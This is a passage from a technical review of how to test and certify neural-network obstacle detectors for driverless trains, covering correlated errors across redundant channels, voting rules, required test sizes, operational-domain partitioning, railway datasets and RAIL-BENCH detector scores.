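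The design still just meets the target with a correlation of 0.2 inside each module, but even a small blind spot shared by all the modules would make it miss the target. To meet it at two demands a day, the six channels can jointly miss no more than about one demand in 830,000, and adding more channels with the same blind spot would not help.

Two demands a day is a cautious assumption, however. With one avoidable encounter in 10,000 hours, as assumed earlier, the channels could miss one obstacle in 1,000 and still meet the target. But fallen trees are among the three things trains hit most often in the accident data of Lahneche and colleagues. If all six channels were poor at detecting trees, they would miss far more than one obstacle in 1,000.

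### Why unfamiliar scenes affect several channels at once

Networks share blind spots partly because they share training data. Railway images are scarce, so separate teams often use the same public collections. They also tend to start from a network already trained on everyday photographs. One system in the review by Ristić-Durrant and colleagues used a detector trained on 328,000 such photographs, then retrained it on 998 railway images. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found correlated errors in all three settings they studied, particularly where models shared algorithms, training data or a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks).

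Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, measured the correlation between the errors of small networks that classified handwritten letters and tiny photographs. For two networks trained on the same images, it was 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.66, while changing the network's structure made almost no difference.

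They also trained five networks on the letters, each about 91% accurate. If the errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about six images in a million, but they were all wrong on about 4%. These tasks are much simpler than watching a railway, so the exact correlations will not carry over to trains. But the results show that training networks separately does not ensure that their errors are independent.

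Networks trained on different images can learn the same omission if the annotators followed similar rules. If neither set of labels includes rocks, both networks learn to treat rocks as background. This is probably the most serious common cause of missed detections for objects outside the trained classes, because adding more images with the same labels will reinforce it.

The main argument for including a conventional channel is that it does not learn from labels. Haxthausen and colleagues regard it as independent of the network because engineers write its rules by hand. But both channels rely on cameras, so a grey coat against grey ballast produces weak edges for the hand-written rules and an unclear pattern for the network.

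Weather affects both channels too. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to recognise when fog has blanked out the image or snow has filled it with noise, and the train would then stop. This is plausible when the whole image is useless. Light fog is harder to recognise, because it may hide a person 400 m away while the nearby track remains clear.

Combining different kinds of sensor helps with some failures, because a radar can still measure distances when low sun blinds a camera. However, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that software faults can freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and that calibration faults can shift the sensors' measurements relative to each other while each sensor still appears healthy. On a train, a small shift could make a person on the track appear to be on the verge.

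### Can a test prove independence?

Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing whether the two channels in a module are independent. For each test image, they would find the pixels on which each channel based its decision, then use a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers would retrain or restructure the network.

This is an odd measure, because two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the person. The pixels they use would therefore be related even if their misses were not. Comparing the misses directly would be clearer, but joint misses are rare. If two channels each miss 4% of obstacles and their misses are independent, 1,000 test obstacles should produce between one and two joint misses. A correlation of 0.05 would more than double that number, yet a χ² test would fail to detect the correlation about half the time.

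The choice of test images matters even more. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar obstacles, a test set containing only familiar ones would show that the two channels fail independently and jointly miss 0.5% of obstacles. That result would be accurate for familiar obstacles, but the joint miss rate across both kinds would be nearly six times as high.

Gottschalk and colleagues derive a more general limit. To prove that the correlation is low enough for redundancy to reduce testing substantially, a developer needs about as much data as for testing the whole system directly. Redundancy can still make a train safer, but the tests must still include a very large number of obstacles.

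### Checkers, dissimilar networks and maps

There are other ways to combine components besides the Bremen design. Their value for unfamiliar objects depends on what the added component looks for.

| Added component | What it contributes | Effect on an object that no channel was trained on |
|---|---|---|
| A similar network | Catches some chance errors | Probably misses it too |
| A dissimilar network | Has partly different weaknesses | May report it under a wrong class |
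| A checker that confirms detections | Removes false alarms | None, because there is no detection to confirm |
| A checker that looks for clear track | Can overrule "no obstacle" | Helps if the object hides the rails or stands out |
| A lidar channel without classes | Measures solid shapes | Helps within the lidar's range |
| A map or earlier images | Reveal what has changed | Help if they are up to date |
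| Satellite positioning and wheel sensors | Confirm where the train is | No direct effect |

**Dissimilar networks.** In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) compared combinations of detectors in a driving simulator. They calculated how often at least one detector was right, counting both real objects and false detections. This is an upper limit for any voting rule, since voting can't produce a correct answer when every detector is wrong.

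One detector scored 80.6%. Using it with five cameras spaced 30 cm apart raised the best possible score to 90.3%, while using five different detectors with one camera raised it to 95.6%. For three versions of YOLO, the best possible score was only 86.9%, lower than for many pairs of unrelated detectors, so the variety of detectors matters more than their number. But all five different detectors were still wrong about 4.4% of the objects and detections, even in a simulator with ordinary road users, and a fallen crane boom would probably be harder to detect.

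A learned detector can be paired with a checker, a simpler conventional program that can reject the detector's answer. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) applies this approach to railway signs and leaves obstacle detection to future work. The checker can test a reported speed sign by looking for the expected shape in that part of the image. Obstacles are harder because a detector that misses a rock reports nothing for such a checker to examine.

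The checker would instead need positive evidence that the track is clear, for example that both rails continue unbroken for the required distance. Many older methods work this way, and most of those in the review by Ristić-Durrant and colleagues look for any object, whatever its class. A crane boom across the track would hide part of the rails and could trigger such a checker, but a person lying between the rails might not, because the body would hide neither rail. According to the review, hand-written rules also work poorly when the light, weather or background changes.

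There is little evidence that conventional methods work. In one test, such a method found 30 of 31 artificial obstacles pasted into a video of a Swedish line. That miss rate of about 3% is close to the figure the Bremen analysis assumes, but with so few obstacles the true rate could easily be above 10%. Pasted objects may also stand out more than real ones.

A train can compare its current view with images from earlier runs on the same line. Japanese researchers took reference images on four runs without obstacles and tested the method on 5,000 images from 17 other runs, with obstacles up to 235 m away. The method needs no list of object classes, so it is well suited to detecting a fallen boom. But Haxthausen and colleagues point out that vegetation, new noise barriers and a ban on weedkiller can change how the surroundings look, so a railway would have to update its reference data regularly.

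A lidar adds an independent channel only if it can detect obstacles without the other sensors. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) distinguishes systems that need all their sensors to build a picture of the surroundings from systems in which each group of sensors can build one alone. If a network combines camera and lidar data before looking for objects, it may learn to disregard lidar points from a rock. A separate lidar channel that reacts to any solid object would not discard those points and could stop the train by itself.

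Of these options, such a lidar channel and a comparison with earlier images seem the most useful additions to a learned camera detector, because neither depends on the object classes the detector has learned. Both have a shorter range than fast trains need. Beyond a few hundred metres, redundancy would again depend mostly on cameras, which are all affected by the same light and weather.

### Voting trades misses for false stops

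The voting rule determines how much redundancy helps. The table compares three rules for three channels, each of which misses 10% of obstacles and reacts to 1% of harmless things, such as shadows and plastic bags. The third column uses the earlier mixture of familiar and unfamiliar obstacles.

| The train brakes if an obstacle is reported by | Misses, independent channels | Misses, with unfamiliar obstacles | False reactions, independent channels |
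|---|---|---|---|
| Any channel | 0.1% | 1.6% | 3% |
| At least two channels | 2.8% | 5.1% | 0.03% |
| All three channels | 27% | 23% | 0.0001% |

Braking whenever any channel reports an obstacle gives the fewest misses but causes three times as many false reactions as a single channel. Majority voting nearly eliminates false reactions, provided that the same harmless object, such as a plastic bag, does not mislead two channels. However, it also discards the report when only one channel notices an unfamiliar object, and that report may be the only warning the train gets.

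Nagao and Machida found a similar trade-off. They scored each combination by average precision, averaged over classes. The best single detector scored 0.588. Five detectors scored 0.563 when any one could report an object, and only 0.410 when all five had to agree. The highest score in that series was 0.609, from four detectors when at least two had to agree. A railway should not choose its voting rule by this score, because the score does not account for how much worse it is to hit a person than to stop for a shadow.

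Experience with trams suggests that false alarms are a practical problem even without voting. Bombardier's collision warning system found the great majority of real obstacles over three years of service, according to Ristić-Durrant and colleagues. But false alarms often made up more than 10% of all detections, the limit its developers had set for drivers' comfort. A driverless train would brake for false alarms that a tram driver can ignore.

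The Bremen design uses the most cautious rule, under which any of its six channels can stop the train. If the railway accepts one needless emergency stop in 10,000 hours, the limit Tagiew adopts, each channel may cause only one in about 60,000 hours. At ten images a second, that is one false alarm in about two billion images. A higher confidence threshold would reduce false alarms, but it might push the miss rate well above 4%. Gleirscher and colleagues cannot calculate from their model how often the train would stop needlessly, because the model includes only obstacles and degraded images, never a clear track.

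## How many rare events must a test set contain?

The calculations for redundant detectors assume a miss rate, such as the 4% per channel in the Bremen design. Someone must measure this rate before a railway can rely on it. A short formula gives the required test size, but it holds only if the test encounters are independent of one another and resemble those in service.

### From a target to a number

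Suppose a detector misses a share p of obstacles. If encounters are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To prove that a detector meets safe.trAIn's 1% target, the tester needs a test so long that a detector with a higher miss rate would rarely pass by luck. At 95% confidence, "rarely" means at most 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.01)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 rounded up, or 299. For small p, n is close to 3/p, so a target of 0.1% requires about 3,000 encounters.

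If the plan allows one miss, the tester must add the probability of exactly one:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

Allowing one miss takes 473 encounters, and allowing two takes 628. The tester has to choose the plan before the test begins. If a team plans for 299 encounters but extends the test to 473 after a miss, a detector with a 1% miss rate has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Retraining the detector after a miss produces a new detector, which needs new encounters because the old ones influenced its training.

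A detector that meets the target can still fail the test. One that misses 0.5% of obstacles has a 22% chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss, and one that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance.

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate that a plain random test needs 367,702 images to estimate a miss rate of about 4% to within 0.1 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. Showing only that the miss rate is below a limit needs far fewer images if the true rate is well below it. About 1,000 independent images could be enough to show, at the same confidence, that a detector with a true miss rate of 2% misses less than 4%.

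### Separate proof for each condition

A detector can meet a 1% miss-rate target while missing every person who is lying down, if such people make up no more than 1% of encounters. A railway that wants to protect them has to test that case separately, and do the same for any other condition in which the detector might be weak.

Separating day from night, dry weather from rain, and standing people from people lying down gives eight combinations. The last column of the table shows the probability that a detector passes all eight tests if its miss rate is only 0.1% in every combination.

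| Misses allowed in each test | Encounters in each test | Encounters in total | Chance of passing all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,392 | 9% |
| 1 | 473 | 3,784 | 50% |
| 2 | 628 | 5,024 | 81% |

The shortest plan is a poor choice for the developer, because even a detector ten times better than the target would usually fail it. Each additional condition with two values doubles the totals.

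### Why video frames do not count as encounters

A camera that takes ten images a second collects 3,000 images in ten approaches of 30 seconds each, but these are not 3,000 independent encounters. Whatever makes a detector miss a person in one image, such as a grey coat or an odd pose, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. A tester who found no misses and treated the images as independent would therefore overstate the evidence for a miss rate of at most 0.1%.

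Statisticians correct for such groups with a simple formula. For k approaches with m images each, where ρ is the correlation between misses in the same approach:

effective number of images = k·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 images are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. Filming each approach at a higher frame rate would hardly help, since the effective number cannot exceed k/ρ. If the target is set per encounter, the tester should count ten encounters. Ten encounters without a miss show only that the detector misses at most 26% of encounters.

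Separate approaches can be related too. A team that drives towards the same mannequin 299 times in one afternoon mostly learns about that mannequin. A careful tester would vary the person, the clothing, the place and the weather, and count near-repeats as one encounter.

Even that may not be enough if the tests are not independent. Peleska and colleagues call justifying independence "the crucial problem" of plain random testing, because a network does not necessarily group images as people do. Two objects that look different to a tester may be the same case for the network. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako derives more cautious limits that allow for correlation, but a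 railway that used them would need a larger test or would have to accept a weaker claim.

### Scenes that nobody listed

All of this assumes the tester knows which conditions to test. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a kind of scene that nobody thought of. The chance that it appears at least once among n random encounters is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 30,000 encounters. One appearance gives little evidence of how well the detector performs on such scenes. Collecting 299 examples would take about three million encounters.

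Ordinary service cannot produce that many encounters. At the rate assumed earlier, one avoidable encounter per 10,000 train-hours, even 299 encounters would take three million train-hours, or about eight years of all the traffic in the region that Lahneche and colleagues studied. The 30,000 encounters would take nearly 800 years.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, put the failure-free running needed to accept a system on its service record at 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. The SIL 1 figure matches the earlier three million hours because a 1% miss rate at that encounter rate corresponds to p = 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and 3/p is then three million hours. They conclude that such records are hard to accumulate and that assessors must analyse the model itself.

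Car makers have the same difficulty. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. They use the term "Approval Trap" for building a vehicle first and then trying to prove its safety by field testing alone. Their alternative is to test the parts and calculate the result for the whole.

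In their example, a car has three sensors of different types and brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. To allow for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate the miss rates as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake only if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the misses are independent, this happens in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Supporting the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

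The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. The correlation formula used earlier for pairs of channels implies that a correlation of only 0.05 between two of the sensors would make a failure roughly ten times as likely. The 1,000 encounters must also be representative, so this method does not reveal unlisted scenes either.

### Using the network to look for what is missing

The Bremen group tries to find gaps in a test set by examining how the trained network divides up all possible images. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's answer changing on the way. Peleska and colleagues then proceed in four steps:

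1. They calculate the classes for the training and validation images and count how often each occurs. Some classes consist of errors, such as images of an obstacle that the network reports as clear track.
2. They draw random test images in batches, each large enough to include every known class.
3. They estimate the miss rate from the batches and add a margin for chance.
4. They calculate how common an undiscovered class could be without having turned up, and count every image in it as a miss.

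The size of a batch comes from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every coupon in a series. If class i turns up with probability pᵢ, the average number of draws needed to see every class is:

E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏(1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx

For m classes that all have the same probability p, this simplifies to (1/p) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). The last few classes take the longest to collect. When only one is missing, the collector waits 1/p draws for it on average.

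Peleska and colleagues work through an invented example with ten types of obstacle and at most two in an image, which makes 55 combinations. They assume three classes of misses and three of false alarms for each combination, or 330 classes in all. They also assume that the network misses an obstacle in 2% of images and gives a false alarm in another 2%. Each class then turns up about once in 8,250 images. The sum for 330 classes is about 6.4, so seeing every class takes 52,617 images on average. In simulations, 90,000 images were always enough. Five such batches make 450,000 images and put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 2.1%.

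They also conclude that an undiscovered class could make up at most about one image in 100,000. The simpler formula gives nearly the same answer, since a class that common has a 99% chance of appearing in 450,000 random images. The limit therefore comes from the number of random images. The division into classes adds a way to notice that an image is new to the network, and some assurance that the tests have covered all of the network's known behaviour.

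For a single detector that already misses 2%, one image in 100,000 is negligible. But a blind spot of that size shared by all six channels of the Bremen design would be about eight times the limit calculated earlier for joint misses.

The method's assumptions are weakest for new objects. Gleirscher and colleagues, who proposed an earlier version, assume that testers can draw independent images from a large database of obstacles on the track. If the database contains no crane boom, the test set won't contain one either. The limit of one in 100,000 applies to the database, and to the railway only if the database contains each kind of obstacle about as often as trains meet it.

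A new object might not form a new class. Suppose an editor gradually fades a fallen boom out of an image until only empty track remains. A network that never detects the boom would probably output "no obstacle" at every stage, so the first and last images could belong to the same class. Only a human label would then reveal the miss, and only if the test set contained such an image.

Gleirscher and colleagues in Bremen calculated classes only for a network that reads handwritten digits, though they expect the method to work for colour images of obstacles. If many test images fit no known class, they retrain the network, which produces a new set of classes, and they must repeat all the tests.

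Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, criticises what appears to be the same method for assuming that the training and validation data are complete and representative. This seems the most serious objection, because incomplete data are the reason to look for undiscovered classes.

### Dividing the ODD into small parts

Testers can also divide up the railway's conditions instead of the network's images. A micro-ODD is a small, precisely described part of the ODD, such as an adult standing within 110 m on straight track in daylight and light rain. The idea comes from the car industry, and *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes it as "divide-and-conquer".

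Thomas and Conrad see micro-ODDs as a partial answer to a problem with software standards, which usually require tests to cover every written requirement. Many of a learned detector's requirements exist only implicitly, in its training data, so an assessor has no list to check. Micro-ODDs provide a list, and for each one the assessor can check whether the training data represent it, whether the test set contains enough independent encounters and whether the detector missed few enough of them. If a micro-ODD has no data, the team knows it still has to collect some.

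Three levels of light, four kinds of weather, three track layouts and six kinds of object make 216 combinations, which need about 65,000 encounters at 299 each. Combinatorial testing, an established way to shorten such lists, could cover every pair of values with as few as 24 scenes. Those scenes might reveal that the detector fails in fog at dusk, but they cannot establish a miss rate of 1%. Wiesbrock also objects that such a selection ignores how often each scene occurs.

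Testers can merge parts if they have good reason to expect the same performance across them. If they are wrong, the merged part hides a weakness just as the overall average did. For example, "person lying down" could combine people lying across the rails, who are fairly easy to see, with people lying between the rails, who are not.

Tests based on micro-ODDs can also miss behaviour that nobody intended, just as tests of conventional software can. Software testers check which lines of code their tests have run, because an untested line may cause such behaviour. Thomas and Conrad point out that this check reveals almost nothing about a neural network, because a single random image can run most of its code, and that there is no generally accepted replacement.

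Above all, the list covers only what someone has specified. Experts traditionally write ODDs by hand early in development, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), which proposes deriving them from data instead. That would capture conditions the experts forgot, but only if the sensors had recorded them. Neither approach would likely have produced a row for the Taichung crane boom. A team can add a row called "other objects" and fill it with things it kept out of the training data. The result is useful, but it covers only the kinds of objects the team thought of, and the next object to fall on the line may be of a different kind.

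### Random, staged and difficult scenes

The conclusions a test allows depend on how the testers obtained the scenes.

| Source of scenes | What the test can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from service | The overall miss rate in service | Performance on kinds too rare to appear in it |
| Staged scenes | The miss rate for each staged kind | How often that kind occurs |
| Search for hard cases | That a weakness exists, and what triggers it | How often it matters, unless the testers know the odds of drawing each scene |

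A random sample is the only one of the three that includes unlisted scenes in their true proportion, but it is expensive and becomes outdated as the railway's surroundings slowly change. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that machine learning generally assumes a fixed population.

Staging is the practical way to collect 299 examples of people lying on the track, but it can mislead if the staged scenes share a feature that real ones lack, such as the reflective vest on the mannequin in the Dutch trial. Peleska and colleagues follow a rule from UL 4600 and count a correct answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason, such as recognising a hat only by the face under it. Under this rule, detecting the mannequin only by its vest would be an error.

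A search for hard cases gives developers the most information per image, but it does not establish a failure rate, even if it finds no failures. A determined search will almost always find some failures, so finding 50 does not mean that the detector is bad.

A search can yield a failure rate if testers control how often they draw each kind of scene. If they draw rainy night scenes 20 times as often as these occur in service, each miss in them counts as a twentieth of a miss. Peleska and colleagues describe another method, by Shi and colleagues, that breaks a rare failure into steps. Testers first measure how often the detector comes close to missing an obstacle, then how often those cases come closer still, and so on. If each of three steps has a probability of 1%, the failure has a probability of one in a million, and a few thousand samples are enough to measure each step. Peleska and colleagues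 object that the method ignores the network's internal structure. It also requires a supply of scenes at every step, and testers can examine only the kinds of scene in that supply.

### Correcting an enriched test set

Any test set with enough rare events to be useful contains a far higher proportion of them than service does, so its raw miss rate is misleading. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, where there are about three dogs for every four cats, the true figure is 90.7%. Both testers could have calculated it by weighting their results for cats and dogs by each animal's share of the population.

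For obstacles, the calculation is:

miss rate in service = sum over all kinds of (share of encounters × miss rate for that kind)

The table applies it to an invented test with 1,000 people.

| Person | Share of encounters in service | Tested | Missed | Contribution to the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing or walking | 94% | 500 | 2 (0.4%) | 0.38% |
| Crouching or sitting | 5% | 300 | 9 (3%) | 0.15% |
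| Lying | 1% | 200 | 40 (20%) | 0.20% |
| All | 100% | 1,000 | 51 (5.1%) | 0.73% |

The raw rate of 5.1% is seven times the weighted one. The weighted rate is below 1%, but it does not yet prove that the detector meets a 1% target. Two misses among 500 standing people are compatible with a true miss rate above 1% for that group, which accounts for nearly all encounters. A test set enriched with rare cases therefore still needs many common ones.

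The weighted rate also depends on each group's share of encounters, which is often little more than an estimate. If people lying down made up 5% of encounters instead of 1%, and people standing made up correspondingly less, the weighted rate would be 1.5%. And a low average does not make it acceptable to miss one in five people lying down. Braband and Schäbe note that assessors must weight errors by importance, not just count them, so a railway might set a separate limit for people lying down, whatever their share.

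Wiesbrock proposes a systematic way to obtain the shares. Experts list the conditions in the ODD, state how common each is and describe how they depend on one another, for instance that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination. Testers can use these probabilities to draw representative test scenes, reweight old results and check whether the training data are balanced. This is much easier than estimating every combination by hand, though the results are only as good as the experts' figures.

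An object that is not on the list has no share and no test results, so weighting leaves it out. A cautious railway could add the likely share of unlisted kinds and assume that the detector misses all of them, as Peleska and colleagues do with undiscovered classes. In the example, the estimate would then exceed 1% if unlisted kinds made up more than 0.27% of encounters.

Estimating that share requires only records of what trains have met, not a detector. Suppose a team wrote its list first and then found that all 921 accidents studied by Lahneche and colleagues fitted it. By the 3/p rule, unlisted kinds would make up at most about 0.33% of such accidents, slightly more than the example allows. Someone would have to read the individual reports to check the fit, because the headings in accident statistics are too broad.

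## What railway test data exist, and how representative are they?

To weight test results by how often each kind of scene occurs, a tester needs recordings of every kind, but public railway recordings are scarce. In *RailGoerl24*, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) count only seven open datasets from 2019 to 2023 that label people in railway scenes, all relatively small.

The table compares the main collections. A multi-sensor frame is everything that a train's sensors record at one moment.

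| Dataset | Size | Sensors | Where | Staged or simulated scenes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 | 8,500 images | Colour camera | 38 countries | None | Few individual objects labelled |
| OSDaR23 | 1,534 multi-sensor frames | Colour and infrared cameras, lidar, radar | Hamburg | Flames, smoke | Under three minutes of recording |
| RailGoerl24 | 12,205 images | Colour camera | One test centre | People and bicycles on the track | One day, no darkness |
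| OSDaR26 | 15,646 multi-sensor frames | Similar to OSDaR23 | Stations, towns and countryside | Some staged scenes | Only 77 scenes |
| R2DATO | About 207 multi-sensor frames | Colour and infrared cameras, lidar | Germany and France | Four simulated obstacles | Only eight real scenes |

### From RailSem19 to OSDaR26

RailSem19 has by far the widest geographical spread, and its images come from 530 videos. But Bätz and colleagues report that, apart from the rails, its annotators outlined only a few objects per image. The dataset is therefore useful for learning what railways look like, but not for counting how many people a detector misses.

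OSDaR23 has 204,091 annotations in 20 classes, including 73,421 of people, but they come from only 45 scenes lasting about 154 seconds in total, during which the train travelled about 426 m. Each annotation marks one object in one sensor's output at one moment, so a person who stays in view of every sensor for one second could account for about a hundred annotations. The rarer classes have few annotations, with 79 of drag shoes and 14 of motorcycles.

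Tagiew and colleagues suggest a split of OSDaR23 that puts scenes from the same stations, such as Altona and Bergedorf, in both the training and test sets. A detector could do well on such a test partly because it was trained on images of the same platforms.

RailGoerl24 includes people in danger on the track, whom the earlier collections lack. On 24 April 2024, amateur actors walked, stood and lay on the tracks of a test centre near Görlitz, with and without warning jackets. They included children and elderly people, and one wore a kangaroo costume. The faces in OSDaR23 are blurred, but Tagiew and colleagues left the actors' faces unaltered because a detector trained on blurred faces may learn to detect the blur.

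The Görlitz camera had a wide lens covering 85.7 degrees. At 110 m, the stopping distance from 40 km/h, a standing person fills only about 4 × 16 pixels in its images, compared with 28 × 118 for the long-range camera used in earlier examples. RailGoerl24 is therefore useful for testing whether a detector recognises a person lying on the track nearby, but of little use for testing detection of distant people.

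OSDaR26 has ten times as many frames as OSDaR23 and adds rural lines, but it still contains about 29 minutes of recording. Even if all 77 scenes showed a person on the track and a detector missed none of them, the result would show only that the detector misses the person in less than about 4% of such scenes.

Deutsche Bahn holds more data than it has released openly. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Multisensor Dataset for AI-Based Environment Perception Published* (2025) describes a dataset from Hamburg and Berlin with over seven million annotations, which organisations can request. If the annotations are as dense as those in OSDaR23, they cover roughly an hour and a half of driving.

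A large dataset can still be poorly labelled. Bätz and colleagues left the pedestrian dataset RAWPED out of their comparison because the labels in its 22,302 images are systematically incomplete. If a detector found an unlabelled person in those images, the detection would be counted as an error, and a detector trained on them would learn to treat some people as background.

### RAIL-BENCH and its five detectors

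RAIL-BENCH was designed as a common test for railway detectors. Bätz and colleagues took its 2,500 images from OSDaR23, OSDaR26, unpublished recordings and YouTube videos used with their owners' permission. They hand-picked the images, favouring complicated scenes such as stations, switches, level crossings and places with track workers. This makes the benchmark more varied than a random sample of the same size, but its raw scores don't estimate performance in ordinary service.

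Splitting the data by location and hiding the answers for the test images prevent two common ways of inflating a score. KIT, which hosts the benchmark, says on its *Object Detection* web page that a site where outside teams can submit results is due to open soon.

Bätz and colleagues tested five detectors. Two were trained only on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Two more were the same models after further training (fine-tuning) on RAIL-BENCH. The fifth, YOLOv8-World, takes text descriptions of objects instead of using a fixed list of classes. Detectors were scored by average precision (AP), on a scale from 0 to 100.

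| | DINO-DETR, COCO only | DINO-DETR, fine-tuned | YOLO11, COCO only | YOLO11, fine-tuned | YOLOv8-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes, easy | 21.6 | 39.6 | 20.4 | 35.1 | 18.7 |
| All classes, moderate | 14.9 | 30.4 | 13.5 | 25.5 | 12.5 |
| All classes, hard | 10.7 | 20.8 | 9.8 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Person | 54.5 | 71.2 | 45.4 | 58.7 | 43.5 |
| Train | 34.7 | 48.4 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Road vehicle | 31.5 | 45.5 | 26.9 | 32.0 | 21.2 |
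| Bicycle | 11.2 | 15.3 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| Signal | 14.9 | 35.1 | 9.1 | 26.7 | 7.0 |
| Signal pole | 0.0 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 19.7 | 0.2 |
| Catenary pole | 0.0 | 51.7 | 0.0 | 39.9 | 3.5 |

For the single-class scores, a detection counts only if its box overlaps the correct one by at least 50%. The scores in the first three rows are averages that also include stricter thresholds, up to 95%, which is one reason they are lower.

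Fine-tuning on railway images improved detection even of people, whom both models had already been trained to detect in everyday photographs. Bicycles were the exception. The fine-tuned DINO-DETR scored only 15.3, and YOLO11's score fell from 6.9 to 4.4. This is a serious weakness, because a bicycle across the rails is one of the more plausible obstacles on a real line.

The difficulty levels depend on how large an object appears and how much of it is hidden. Easy objects fill at least 50 × 50 pixels and are less than a quarter hidden. Moderate ones fill at least 30 × 30 pixels and are less than three-quarters hidden. The hard level includes all objects. With the long-range camera used in earlier examples, a standing person counts as easy only up to about 125 m and as moderate only up to about 210 m. Under the earlier braking assumptions, a train travelling at about 57 km/h needs 210 m to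 stop, so at higher speeds a person at the stopping distance counts only at the hard level. Because that level also includes the easy objects, the score for distant objects alone is probably below 20.8.

RAIL-BENCH also tests whether software can trace the rails, which it must do to tell whether a person is in the train's path. The best model scored 62.5 when its lines had to lie within about 16 cm of the real rails. However, the tolerance is never less than five pixels, which is about 40 cm at 600 m with the same long-range camera.

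A third test, on vegetation, shows how much labelling rules matter. RailSem19 labels overgrown track as track. Bätz and colleagues trained one DeepLabV3+ model on RailSem19 and another on RAIL-BENCH, then checked how well each marked plants between the rails in 65 test images. The overlap with the correct area was 16.7% for the RailSem19 model and 60.3% for the RAIL-BENCH model. For low plants alone, it was 0.1% and 39.9%. Both models had the same design, so the difference must come from the training images and their labels.

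### What a score of 71.2 means

The best detector's 71.2 for people does not mean that it misses 28.8% of them. AP combines two simpler measures:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real objects

*Development of Data-Factory toolchain and perform ML/AI model training* (Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a detector that reports 90 pedestrians when there are 100, with 80 of its reports correct. Its precision is 89% (80 of 90) and its recall is 80% (80 of 100). Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the mean precision across recall levels from 0 to 100%, with precision counted as zero at any level the detector never reaches.

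Very different detectors can therefore get the same score. One that finds 71% of people with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, has an AP of 71. So does one that finds everybody but is wrong in 29% of its detections at every threshold. On a train, the first would miss many people and the second would keep making the train brake for nothing. An AP of 71.2 shows only that the detector found at least 71.2% of the labelled people at its most sensitive setting, and a railway would probably have to use a less sensitive one.

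The overlap rule can also count a useful detection as a miss. It divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. At 607 m, the stopping distance from 100 km/h, a person is about 5 pixels wide. If the detector's box is 2 pixels too far to one side, the overlap is 3/7, or 43%, and the benchmark counts both a missed person and a false detection. The box is off by about 16 cm, and the train would still brake.

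AP is also calculated from detections in single images, whereas a safety target applies to whole encounters. Suppose a detector misses 30% of people in each image. If its misses were independent from one image to the next, the chance of missing the same person in ten images in a row would be about six in a million. If it always missed the same people, it would still miss 30% of them after ten images. RAIL-BENCH cannot distinguish these cases, because its images are single views picked from different places. Most of the people in them would also not count as encounters under the safety target, since many are passengers on platforms. One image contains 71 labelled people, and each counts as much towards AP as a lone person on the track.

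### Objects outside the seven classes

In the table, the two models trained only on COCO scored 0.0 on catenary poles because COCO has no class for them, even though the poles are large and appear in most railway scenes. After fine-tuning, the same models reached 39.9 and 51.7. RAIL-BENCH could measure this failure only because its annotators had labelled the poles.

RAIL-BENCH has no labels for rocks, pallets or crane booms, so the table cannot show whether a detector misses them. Two detectors with identical scores might respond completely differently to a fallen boom. Adding an eighth class for rocks would measure how detectors respond to rocks, but developers would then train on them, so rocks would no longer be unknown objects.

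Describing objects to the detector in words did not solve the problem either. YOLOv8-World scored 43.5 for people, but only 3.5 for the prompt "tall pole with overhead wires" and 0.2 for signal poles. It might do better with rocks or pallets, which are common outside railways.

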